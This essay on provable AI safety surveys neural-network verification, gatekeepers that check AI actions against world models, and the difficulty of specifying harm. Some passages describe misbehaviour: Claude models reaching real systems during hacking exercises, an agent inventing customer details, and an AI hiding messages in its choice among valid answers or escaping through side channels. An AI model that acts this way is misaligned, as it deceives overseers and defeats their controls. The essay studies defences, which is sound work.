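But weak assurance today does not mean that empirical methods have reached their limit. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claims about automated research and found that a staff survey had too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Better surveys and earlier warning signs would fix some of this without any theorems. Other problems are more fundamental. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a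 report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of nearly 200 people, describes tests that use a fraction of the computing power available in deployment, and benchmarks on which models have surpassed the expert graders.

Both sides can learn from four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

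The missed incident supports the second premise, since a large search by people who wanted to find problems still overlooked one. But a proof would probably have started from the same false assumption about the network, although stating that assumption explicitly would have let someone test the connection before the exercise began.

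## Checking an AI's outputs instead of the AI itself

Proving a large neural network safe would require showing that no possible input leads to a harmful output. Most advocates of provable safety have given up on that, and instead propose leaving the network unverified and checking each output before it takes effect.

### Why proofs about large networks fail

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a verifier can in principle work out the range of its outputs from the range of its inputs. The method that takes the least computation replaces every number with an interval and does the arithmetic on the intervals, but this ignores how the numbers are related. For example, if x is anywhere between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. A verifier that treats the two x's as unrelated calculates a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 1 − 0, so it gets a range of −1 to 1. That range is sound, since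 it includes 0, but it is too wide, and the verifier has to use it as the input range for the next layer.

The excess width of interval bounds grows with network depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them, another subtracts the second from the first, and the next layer adds the two results. The output is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. Stacking ten such pairs of layers would make the range about a thousand times too wide. In the paper's experiments, using plain intervals for some layers moved the output bounds by up to about 6 in four-layer networks and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

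Better methods track how each number depends on the original inputs, so that x − x cancels. They still must handle neurons that leave positive numbers unchanged but turn negative ones into zero. If the bounds do not determine whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, an exact verifier has to split the problem in two, and 60 such neurons could produce about a billion billion cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

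An annual competition shows how well neural network verification works in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but the largest network had 138 million parameters, whereas large language models have many billions. One set of problems used vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but these had at most 76,000 parameters because the designers kept them shallow and narrow.

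Most of the image problems are also local. A typical one is to determine whether a classifier would give the same answer if every colour value in one particular picture changed by up to 1/255, and a proof does not cover any other picture. Some problems cover every state of a system, but they involve controllers with a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

AI has become good at writing verifiers. Developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and itSolved 3,108 problems, placing second. It combines known techniques with a search method that may be new, but it did not remove the limits on size.

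Hatfield-Dodds argues that many proofs reach irrelevant conclusions because they treat a network's numbers as exact, when computers round them. The competition's organisers met a mild form of this problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can count as valid or invalid depending on how the computer rounds.

The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine for which verification methods already exist. But their translation covers a one-layer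 transformer and starts from a table with a row for every sequence up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of up to two tokens, that table would have 2.5 billion rows.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first understanding how the network works. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The researchers then found that the models give most attention to the largest number and copy it. A proof based on this explanation requires checking far fewer cases, but it has to use worst-case assumptions for everything the explanation leaves out.

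| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three parts and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models themselves were equally accurate in every row. The proofs lost accuracy because they have to allow for the possibility that small unexplained effects in different parts of a model all push the same way. Larger models have more parts, so the allowance grows. Dougherty regards the work as roughly a negative result, because even these proofs, for a toy task, would take far too much computation on a modern transformer. Dougherty now considers applying formal methods to the network itself a nonstarter.

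Later work has so far supported that judgement. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. It gives a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a tool that breaks down the activity of all a network's layers into one shared set of features. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave informative bounds for single layers. For a whole model, the errors are still so large that the bound is vacuous.

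In a reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro agreed that this kind of verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He said this is why his papers focus on gatekeepers.

### How a gatekeeper works

A gatekeeper sits between the AI and whatever the AI controls, and repeats the same cycle:

1. The AI receives the current state of the system and proposes an action, along with a certificate that the action is safe.
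2. The checker tests whether the certificate proves that the action meets the specification in every outcome the world model allows.
3. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails or arrives too late, the fallback controller acts instead.
4. Sensors report the new state, and the cycle begins again.

Checking a certificate for each action is much easier than verifying the network, since each certificate covers one action in one known situation. The AI also does the hard part, finding the certificate. If the AI cannot justify its proposals, whether through incompetence or malice, it achieves nothing, but the fallback controller keeps the system safe. This assumes that the AI has no other way to influence the system.

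Consider an AI that controls the flow of water into a tank. The tank holds 100 units and now contains 80. The world model says that customers use between 5 and 15 units per hour, and the specification says that the tank must not overflow. Assume that water flows in and out steadily. If the AI proposes to add u units over the next hour, the level will be highest if customers use only 5, so the action is safe if

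```
80 + u − 5 ≤ 100
         u ≤ 25
```

The gatekeeper accepts a proposal to add 20 units because the level can reach at most 95, but it rejects a proposal to add 30 because the level could reach 105. The certificate is one line of arithmetic. The AI might have used an enormous demand-forecasting network to choose 20, but the gatekeeper can check the proposal without any information about that network.

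The refused proposal might have been safe, since adding 30 units would have left the tank at 95 if customers had used 15. A gatekeeper has to refuse an action that is unsafe in any outcome it allows for, even if the action is safe in most of them, and these refusals can cost the operator money. The gatekeeper also relies on the model's range for demand. If customers used fewer than 5 units, even an approved inflow could cause an overflow.

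### Why a short check can be enough

The check above covers one hour, but the operator wants a tank that never overflows. Ammann proposes that the gatekeeper check recoverability, which means proving that after the next action, the fallback controller will still be able to keep the system safe. The gatekeeper then does not have to prove that the AI will behave well indefinitely. Engineers can verify the fallback controller once, in advance, because it is simple.

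For the tank, the fallback could be to close the inlet. The level then falls by at least 5 units per hour until the tank is empty, so the tank cannot overflow from any level up to 100. Suppose the level is at most 100 now, and the gatekeeper approves only actions that leave it at most 100 an hour later. At that point, either the gatekeeper approves another action or the inlet closes, and the tank is safe in both cases. The same argument applies to every later hour, by induction, as in the proof about reversing lists but with hours in place of list items.

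The fallback has to suit the specification. If the tank must not run dry either, closing the inlet is no longer safe, because customers could empty the tank in less than six hours. A better rule would add 15 units in the next hour if the level is 90 or lower, and nothing otherwise. If the tank starts at any level between 0 and 100, this rule keeps it within those limits as long as demand stays between 5 and 15.

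The check also has to cover enough time for the fallback to take effect. Suppose the only danger is overflow, but the inlet takes an hour to respond. The inflow the AI chooses now will then continue for a second hour even if the gatekeeper orders the inlet to close. The condition becomes 80 + 2u − 10 ≤ 100, so the largest safe inflow is 15, and the proposal of 20 that passed before could now bring the level to 110. Ammann describes a gatekeeper of this kind that checks at least two steps ahead, in a design control engineers call a black-box simplex architecture.

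This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can prove anything about the distant future, but it works only for systems that can reach a safe state. A tank can, and so can a train with working brakes. Biological research may not be able to, because no controller can recall a virus that has left the laboratory.

### Objections to the design

Gatekeepers are poorly suited to checking language, which is much of what people want from AI. Harmful advice is hard to specify, and a fallback controller cannot undo the effect of text that someone has already read. Ammann accepts this and does not think the approach is promising for chatbots. She recommends it for well-understood settings such as electrical grids and supply chains. Many separate gatekeepers, each for a narrow use, might together cover a wide range of work.

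Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates use narrow, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, since Ammann wants gatekeepers for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a gatekeeper that let such an AI write freely to people would not stop it from exploiting them. Her position is consistent only if the AI never sends free text to anyone, which rules out most current uses of AI.

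Dougherty's version would let the AI affect the world only by submitting programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification written by people. The AI would still be useful, since programs can do a great deal and their specifications are often precise. Dougherty expects that a sufficiently powerful AI could still escape through side channels, which are physical effects, such as timing, that the specification leaves out. The proposal therefore relies on AI becoming superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

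Another objection concerns proposals to build AI only as a tool that answers questions and never acts. Hatfield-Dodds argues that such a tool is one step from being an agent. Somebody will ask it which action would be best, have it put the answer in the form of commands for a robot, and run the commands in a loop:

```
repeat:
    action = ask_tool("What should the robot do next?")
    robot.run(action)
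```

Omohundro replies that the tool should accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and that machines should be built to require the proofs. A robot with a gatekeeper would reject an unsafe command whether it came from a person, a tool or a loop. But anyone can build a robot without a gatekeeper. Omohundro acknowledges that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of harm, so he wants to secure the infrastructure they might attack. The objection therefore defeats the idea that a tool is safe because it only answers questions, but gatekeepers can still block unsafe commands on the machines that have them.

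An AI could also misuse its freedom to choose among valid answers. The checker doesn't examine why the AI chose an action, so the choice could carry a hidden message to another system or to a later copy of the same AI. In the tank example, every whole number from 0 to 25 passes. A choice among these 26 options can carry about 4.7 bits of information, which adds up to more than 100 bits a day.

Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would control at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, designers could instead limit how much information the choice can carry. In the tank example, they could make the answer unique by asking for the largest safe inflow, which is 25. But finding that answer takes only simple arithmetic, so the AI would be unnecessary. The proposal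 suits problems whose single best answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the cheapest schedule for a fleet of lorries. Engineering design problems seldom have a single best answer, because many different bridges can carry the same load.

### Gatekeepers for language-model agents

Developers now connect language models to tools that run commands, move money and change records. These actions have a fixed format, so a program can check them even though it could not check the model's prose. Several recent studies have tested gatekeepers of this kind, most of which check much less than the proposals above require.

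The simplest check is whether an action is valid at all. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks an agent's commands before they run. This checker tests whether the syntax is correct, whether the named program exists and whether that program accepts the options. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. The checks on syntax and program names caught half of all the errors with no false alarms, because they use the computer's own rules. Every false alarm came from valid options missing from the checker's list, which it had compiled from imperfect help pages. A typical check took under three milliseconds.

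Althoubi also studied agents' edits to program files. Edits that identified the lines to replace by number damaged 99.1% of files without an error message when someone had since added or removed a line above them. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace caused no silent damage, provided the program applying them refused ambiguous matches. These protections are useful against honest mistakes but not against bad intentions, because a correctly spelled command to delete a company's records would pass.

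The system in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the gatekeeper that advocates describe. It requires each action to be expressed as logical constraints. A solver, a program that can determine whether a set of constraints is contradictory, then tests the action against fixed safety rules. The system derives the proof from the action itself instead of using one written by the agent, because a model's proof might not match what the model then does.

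Wu and colleagues tested their gatekeeper in two settings. In one, agents tried to get forbidden money transfers past the rules, for example by splitting a plan into steps that looked harmless. In the other, an agent tried over twelve rounds to smuggle data out of a simulated company. No attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate action, and the core logical check took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues state that the results assume the agent cannot go around the gatekeeper, alter the solver or rewrite the rules, and that the guarantee does not cover side channels. Both settings also have rules that are easy to write down, so a perfect score there is weak evidence of how the system would perform on tasks whose rules are harder to specify.

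Blocking an agent's bad actions does not ensure that it does its job properly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tau-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change bookings and orders, but company policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity first, get explicit consent for irreversible changes and never make up data. The researchers compared an agent working alone, an agent with a verifier that lacked the policy rules, and an agent with a verifier that had them. They ran 2,970 conversations in total, using two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

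When the verifier rejected an action, it explained why and the agent tried again. In the shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet the agent completed only 0.6% of the tasks both correctly and within the rules:

| Model and setting | Agent alone: completed (safely) | With policy verifier: completed (safely) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
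| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Even without the verifier, the agents almost never completed a task safely. Adding it hardly changed how many tasks they completed, and it noticeably improved safe completion only for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as the versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

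The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. At most 157 of GPT-OSS-20B's 345 shop conversations with the policy verifier included any intervention, yet nearly every task it completed involved a violation. The main violation was inventing customer or order details. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The verifier probably missed many such inventions, which a separate audit program caught later.

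The verifier in this study was the same small language model as the agent, in a different role, and it had no proofs to check. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, although this happened in only 28 conversations. So the study is weak evidence against gatekeepers that use a sound checker. To catch invented details, Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the model's judgement with a program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier result from the shop's systems, a rule precise enough for a sound checker to apply.

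Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) say that nobody has yet replicated the study. Their paper, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. They gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty grade. They consider checking actions as they happen the most mature way to enforce safety, and mention a study of household agents in which it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But they found that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

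Whether checking one step at a time is enough depends on what happens when the gatekeeper blocks an action. If it blocks a bank transfer, the money stays where it is, which is usually safe, so single-step checks can provide lasting protection, as they do for the tank. But an airline's AI agent might cancel a customer's flight and then have the new booking blocked. Doing nothing at that point would leave the customer stranded, so the gatekeeper should have checked both steps before allowing the cancellation.

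## Whether the world can be modelled well enough

A gatekeeper cannot guard against anything its world model leaves out. In the tank example, it approved an inflow of 20 units because the level, then 80, could reach at most 95 with demand between 5 and 15. But suppose the tank has no lid, and up to 10 units of rain can fall into it in an hour. With 10 units of rain and only 5 of demand, the level would reach 105, and the tank, which holds 100, would overflow. The proof would still be valid for the gatekeeper's model, which does not include rain.

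### The price of a sound model

Engineers can make the model sound again by adding the rain. An inflow of u units over the next hour is then safe if

```
80 + u + 10 − 5 ≤ 100
              u ≤ 15
```

The old model allowed an inflow of up to 25 units, so the operator loses 10 of them, even in hours when no rain falls. If up to 30 units of rain could fall, the level could reach 80 + 30 − 5 = 105 with the inlet closed, so the gatekeeper could not prove that any inflow is safe, even zero.

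A model that allows for up to 30 units of rain is also sound where no more than 10 ever falls, because it over-approximates the possible rainfall. Engineers who don't know the true maximum can therefore stay safe by guessing high, but the higher they guess, the less the gatekeeper lets the AI do.

The rain also makes the fallback fail. When the tank had a lid, closing the inlet lowered the level by at least 5 units an hour. With 10 units of rain and 5 of demand an hour, the level rises by 5 instead, so the engineers need a drain and a new proof that covers it.

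Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for soundness. Leaving out probabilities, it amounts to this:

```
describe(next(x)) ⊆ model_next(describe(x))
```

In this condition, x is the exact state of the real tank, next(x) is the set of states that could follow it, and "describe" translates a state into the model's terms, here the water level. The model has to include every level the real tank could reach. With an inflow of 20, the real tank could end the hour anywhere from 85 to 105, but the model without rain includes only 85 to 95, so it fails the condition.

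The range widens as we predict further ahead. Demand and rain each add 10 units of uncertainty an hour, so after five hours without a measurement the range is 100 units wide and covers the whole tank. Reading the level every hour prevents this. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, errors multiply instead of adding up. If an error doubles at each step, an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after 20 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

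### Dickson's three limits

The first three limits in Dickson's critique concern the world model. Dickson starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

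That is a good measure of what engineers gain by verifying only code. It is weaker evidence that nobody can model a physical process for a proof, because PropCheck does not attempt to model one. Aviation offers a partial counterexample. In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Their proof covers the motion of the aircraft, but it assumes the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulation to examine problems that the proof uncovered.

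Dickson's second limit is that the gravest threats are too complex to model. The main example is a 2022 simulation of a "minimal" bacterium, which has few genes beyond those it needs to live. It was perhaps the most advanced cell simulation at the time, but it covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all far more complicated than the bacterium's.

This evidence is now out of date. In March 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues) described a simulation of the same kind of cell through its whole cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth and division. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where the team is based, says the researchers repeatedly tested the simulation against experiments and refined it. On average, the simulated cells divided within about two minutes of the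 time real cells take, according to Particle.news' summary, *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium’s Full Life Cycle*. Simulating one cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the cycle takes in a real cell.

The progress is impressive, but a simulated human body is still out of reach. The model leaves out how the cell responds to stress and to other cells, which would matter a great deal in an infection. Although the average error is small, some cells could divide much earlier or later than the simulation predicts, and a safety proof would need bounds that include all of them.

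Complexity can be a problem even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to somebody else's database and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. Proving that the program does what its owner wants is feasible, but proving that it never harms any other system would require a model of every system it might contact. Omohundro's answer is to verify the systems people want to protect, so that nobody has to predict everything an attacker might do.

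The third limit is that a model needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Even then, it would show only how the cells are connected, not what they are doing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They propose inferring such facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

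### Bounds instead of predictions

Ammann answers all three limits with her point that a sound model need not be exact. Omohundro gave a simple example, a weight on a spring. Let m be its mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. Its energy is

```
E = ½mv² + ½kx²
```

Without friction, E never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. Friction only lowers E, so the limit holds even if nobody has measured the friction. Proving that the weight will never hit a wall two metres away may therefore not require that measurement, although predicting where the weight will be in an hour would.

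Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies is too strong as a general rule, since some bounds need no simulation. But proving such a bound requires finding a quantity that behaves as simply as the spring's energy. Another commenter thought it highly unlikely that complex neural networks have such a quantity, and Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail.

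Omohundro also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Even if that is true, nobody can use it to calculate most everyday events. Engineers instead use approximations suited to particular materials and conditions, and check them by experiment. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such approximations as a key challenge. Until somebody solves it, most sound models will depend on measurements as well as theory.

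Ammann also wants models that can express different kinds of ignorance. An ordinary probabilistic model gives each event a single probability. With imprecise probability, a model can give a range instead, and for some quantities it can list only the possible values without assigning them probabilities.

This makes a proof possible for the tank that might receive 30 units of rain. With the inlet closed, the tank overflows only if more than 25 units fall in an hour, since it has room for 20 and customers use at least 5. Suppose weather records show that the chance of such a downpour in any hour is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The verifier can use the higher figure to prove that the risk of overflow is at most one in 10,000, without knowing how demand varies between 5 and 15. An operator who accepts that risk can rely on the proof and leave the inlet closed. However, the proof depends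 on the weather records, which a changing climate could make misleading.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to modelling people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they would represent each person by a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. This works for a pedestrian, whose top speed limits the possibilities. For someone reading an AI's advice, the set would have to include the most harmful reaction imaginable. The gatekeeper would then block almost every message, as it blocked every inflow when 30 units of rain were possible.

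Models can also leave out detail and still be useful. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. According to Ammann, the engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. A safety proof would need such a limit.

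A model that leaves out too much detail can leave out a danger. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro used the accident to argue for stronger guarantees in engineering. A commenter replied that it is impossible to prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, but trivial to prove it from a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro accepted that proof cannot prevent physical failures and said the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage.

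Adversaries make such omissions more dangerous. Programmers normally assume that reading one part of a computer's memory leaves the rest unchanged. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can expose secret keys. Years of normal use had supported the assumption because normal programs seldom use memory in this way. Omohundro would model the electrical effect and rewrite programs so that they provably never trigger it. This would deal with Rowhammer, but nobody can show that there are no other effects like it.

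Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that in many of the worst scenarios an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for somebody to model it. This argument has some force, but they overlook that an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every outcome. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that people cannot audit.

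### Watching for a wrong model

A run-time monitor can reveal an omission from the model, such as the rain, while the system is running. Suppose the gatekeeper uses the model that omits rain and has approved an inflow of 20. The model predicts that the level after half an hour will be at most 87.5. With heavy rain and low demand, the real level is 92.5, so the monitor detects that the model is wrong and closes the inlet. The rain still raises the level by 5 units an hour, but the operators have another hour and a half to open a drain before the tank overflows. Without the monitor, the tank would overflow 48 minutes after the start.

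Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless fails because this guarantee depends on the model, and the error budget shows what a monitor can add. There, e was the risk that the proof allows and d was the chance that the model is unsound. Let c be the chance that the monitor and the fallback prevent harm when the model is unsound. Then

```
P(harm) ≤ e + d × (1 − c)
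```

If d is 5% and the monitor works nine times out of ten, the second term falls from 5% to 0.5%. But nobody can derive c from the model, because c describes what happens when the model is wrong. Engineers have to estimate it by experiment, for example by deliberately introducing faults, so the safety of the whole system still depends partly on ordinary testing.

Monitoring can reveal errors in a model but cannot prove the model correct. A month of readings within the predicted range might only mean that conditions the model gets wrong, such as rain, did not occur. Monitoring also helps only if the sensors can detect the problem while there is still time to act, and an intelligent adversary might interfere with the sensors or keep its behaviour within the expected range. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA),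 describes monitoring as a way to add defence in depth.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The best-known argument about world models began with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design and release a deadly virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed to stop them at several stages. An AI that designs biological molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesisers would not run without a proof of safety.

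Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks predicting how a new sequence would affect a person would take quantum chemistry. Dickson argued that the only way to predict a new virus's effects precisely is to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years.

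Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of approved sequences, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board, and had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. The synthesiser would make only sequences with the board's digital signature, and it would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then concern the machine and would need no model of the human body. It would still be difficult, because somebody would have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Dickson doubts anyone can do this without intrusive inspections. The list would also block every new sequence until the board had assessed it, and researchers often need new sequences.

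Ammann defends something more ambitious. She agrees that nobody can predict the exact course of an illness, but she argues that a conservative test could rule out infection. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so the test would approve a genetic sequence only if none of the proteins it encodes could help a virus do so. Like other sound over-approximations, the test would reject some acceptable cases, including some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the test is too hard for current methods. Even if it worked, it would cover only infection of people, not poisons or crop diseases.

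The participants were therefore arguing about at least four different guarantees:

| Guarantee | Role in the dispute | What the model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | Omohundro's explanation of the proposal | The machine and attempts to tamper with it |
| The machine cannot make certain known pathogens | An easy early task, according to Dalrymple and colleagues | The machine and a way to recognise those pathogens |
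| No approved sequence can produce a virus that infects people | Ammann's conservative test | How viral proteins interact with human cells |
| Nothing the machine makes will harm people | The guarantee that the critics attack | Human biology and how people use the product |

The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes an example of the last of these, an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. "Provably safe for humans" is a natural description of that guarantee, so the critics did not invent it. Their objection to it is strong, but it does not apply to the approved list, which leaves the biological problem to the board. The board has to decide what counts as harmful and can make mistakes.

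### Where the two sides agree

Neither side expects anyone to model an individual human mind well enough for a safety proof. Ammann also considers her approach a poor fit for subjects dominated by chaos. It can still include people if their individual differences average out.

The total demand on an electrical grid can be easier to predict than the demand from any one home. Suppose each of a million homes uses 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1 kilowatt. If the homes vary independently, their total use averages a million kilowatts with a standard deviation of 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1% of the total. But a cold evening makes many people turn up the heating together, so the model has to include the weather. An AI that could persuade many customers at once would also make their use less independent, which is one reason a grid controller is easier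 to model than a chatbot with millions of users.

The critics are less confident about physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. Dickson expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer by proving properties of their approximate models of the world, and to help keep bugs out of the software that runs power plants and waterworks, but does not expect a guarantee that a car will never crash. Both sides agree that verification works for software and that nobody can model human psychology for a proof, but they disagree about much of the physical infrastructure.

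Research on the disputed middle is still at an early stage. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, whose teams are developing mathematical languages for soundly over-approximating many kinds of system. Ammann says the programme wants to be able to model systems including electrical grids, water treatment, epidemics and robots working around people, but she gives no measured error for a model of any of them. The programme's applications will start with cybersecurity, where the surroundings are mostly other software. For scientific models of subjects such as the climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests the verifier may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, so a climate model could pass the check and still be wrong.

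## Whether safety can be written down precisely

Even a perfect world model only predicts what an action will do. A proof of safety also needs a definition of unacceptable results that a verifier can apply.

### A verified program that does nothing useful

Suppose a program should find the items that two lists share. Given 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it should return 2, 3. GPT-4 wrote a specification for this task in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". In simpler notation, its two rules are:

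```
for every item x:           x in result ==> x in a and x in b
for all positions i < j:    result[i] != result[j]
```

The first line requires every item x in the result to appear in both lists, a and b. The second forbids duplicates. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both, because an empty result has no items that could break either rule. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) corrects the specification by replacing ==> in the first line with <==>, so that an item is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

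Lahiri also describes an automatic way to find such holes before anyone writes the program. It takes an example with a known answer, changes the answer to make it wrong, and checks whether the specification still accepts it. For the two lists above:

| Proposed result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
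| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification rejects two of the four wrong answers, and the corrected one rejects all four. Similar tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed. But the result depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. For example, the corrected specification accepts the answer 3, 2, which is wrong if the order matters.

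Only the user can settle whether a specification matches what they meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of the 2, and another might want 1, 3, 4, with no 2. Both readings are reasonable, and a proof that a program follows one doesn't help someone who meant the other.

Sometimes neither the user nor the expert notices that a specification differs from what they intended. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from Computer Things, takes an example from a collection of verified versions of a small program that pads text to a fixed width. The Lean version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with vowel marks, because the computer stores the letter and its marks as several characters, while a reader sees one.

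### Why "harm nothing" is harder than "do this"

A specification for a task relates each input to an acceptable output. A specification for harmlessness has a different form:

```
Task:      for every input i:
               Correct(i, program(i))

Harmless:  for every system s in the world,
           and every sequence of actions a that the program can take:
               not Harms(a, s)
```

A specification of a program's task covers only the program and its data, while a specification of its harmlessness covers everything the program might affect. "Harm" also needs a different definition for a database, a patient and a fishery.

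One commenter used the example of a program setting off an unknown bug in somebody else's database to argue that safety is hard to specify as well as to model. It is easy to specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but harder to rule out setting off the bug. A rule against contacting other computers would be precise, but it would make most programs useless. A rule that allows only requests the database officially supports would not help, because those requests trigger the bug. Nobody can write a rule against triggering particular bugs without knowing what they are.

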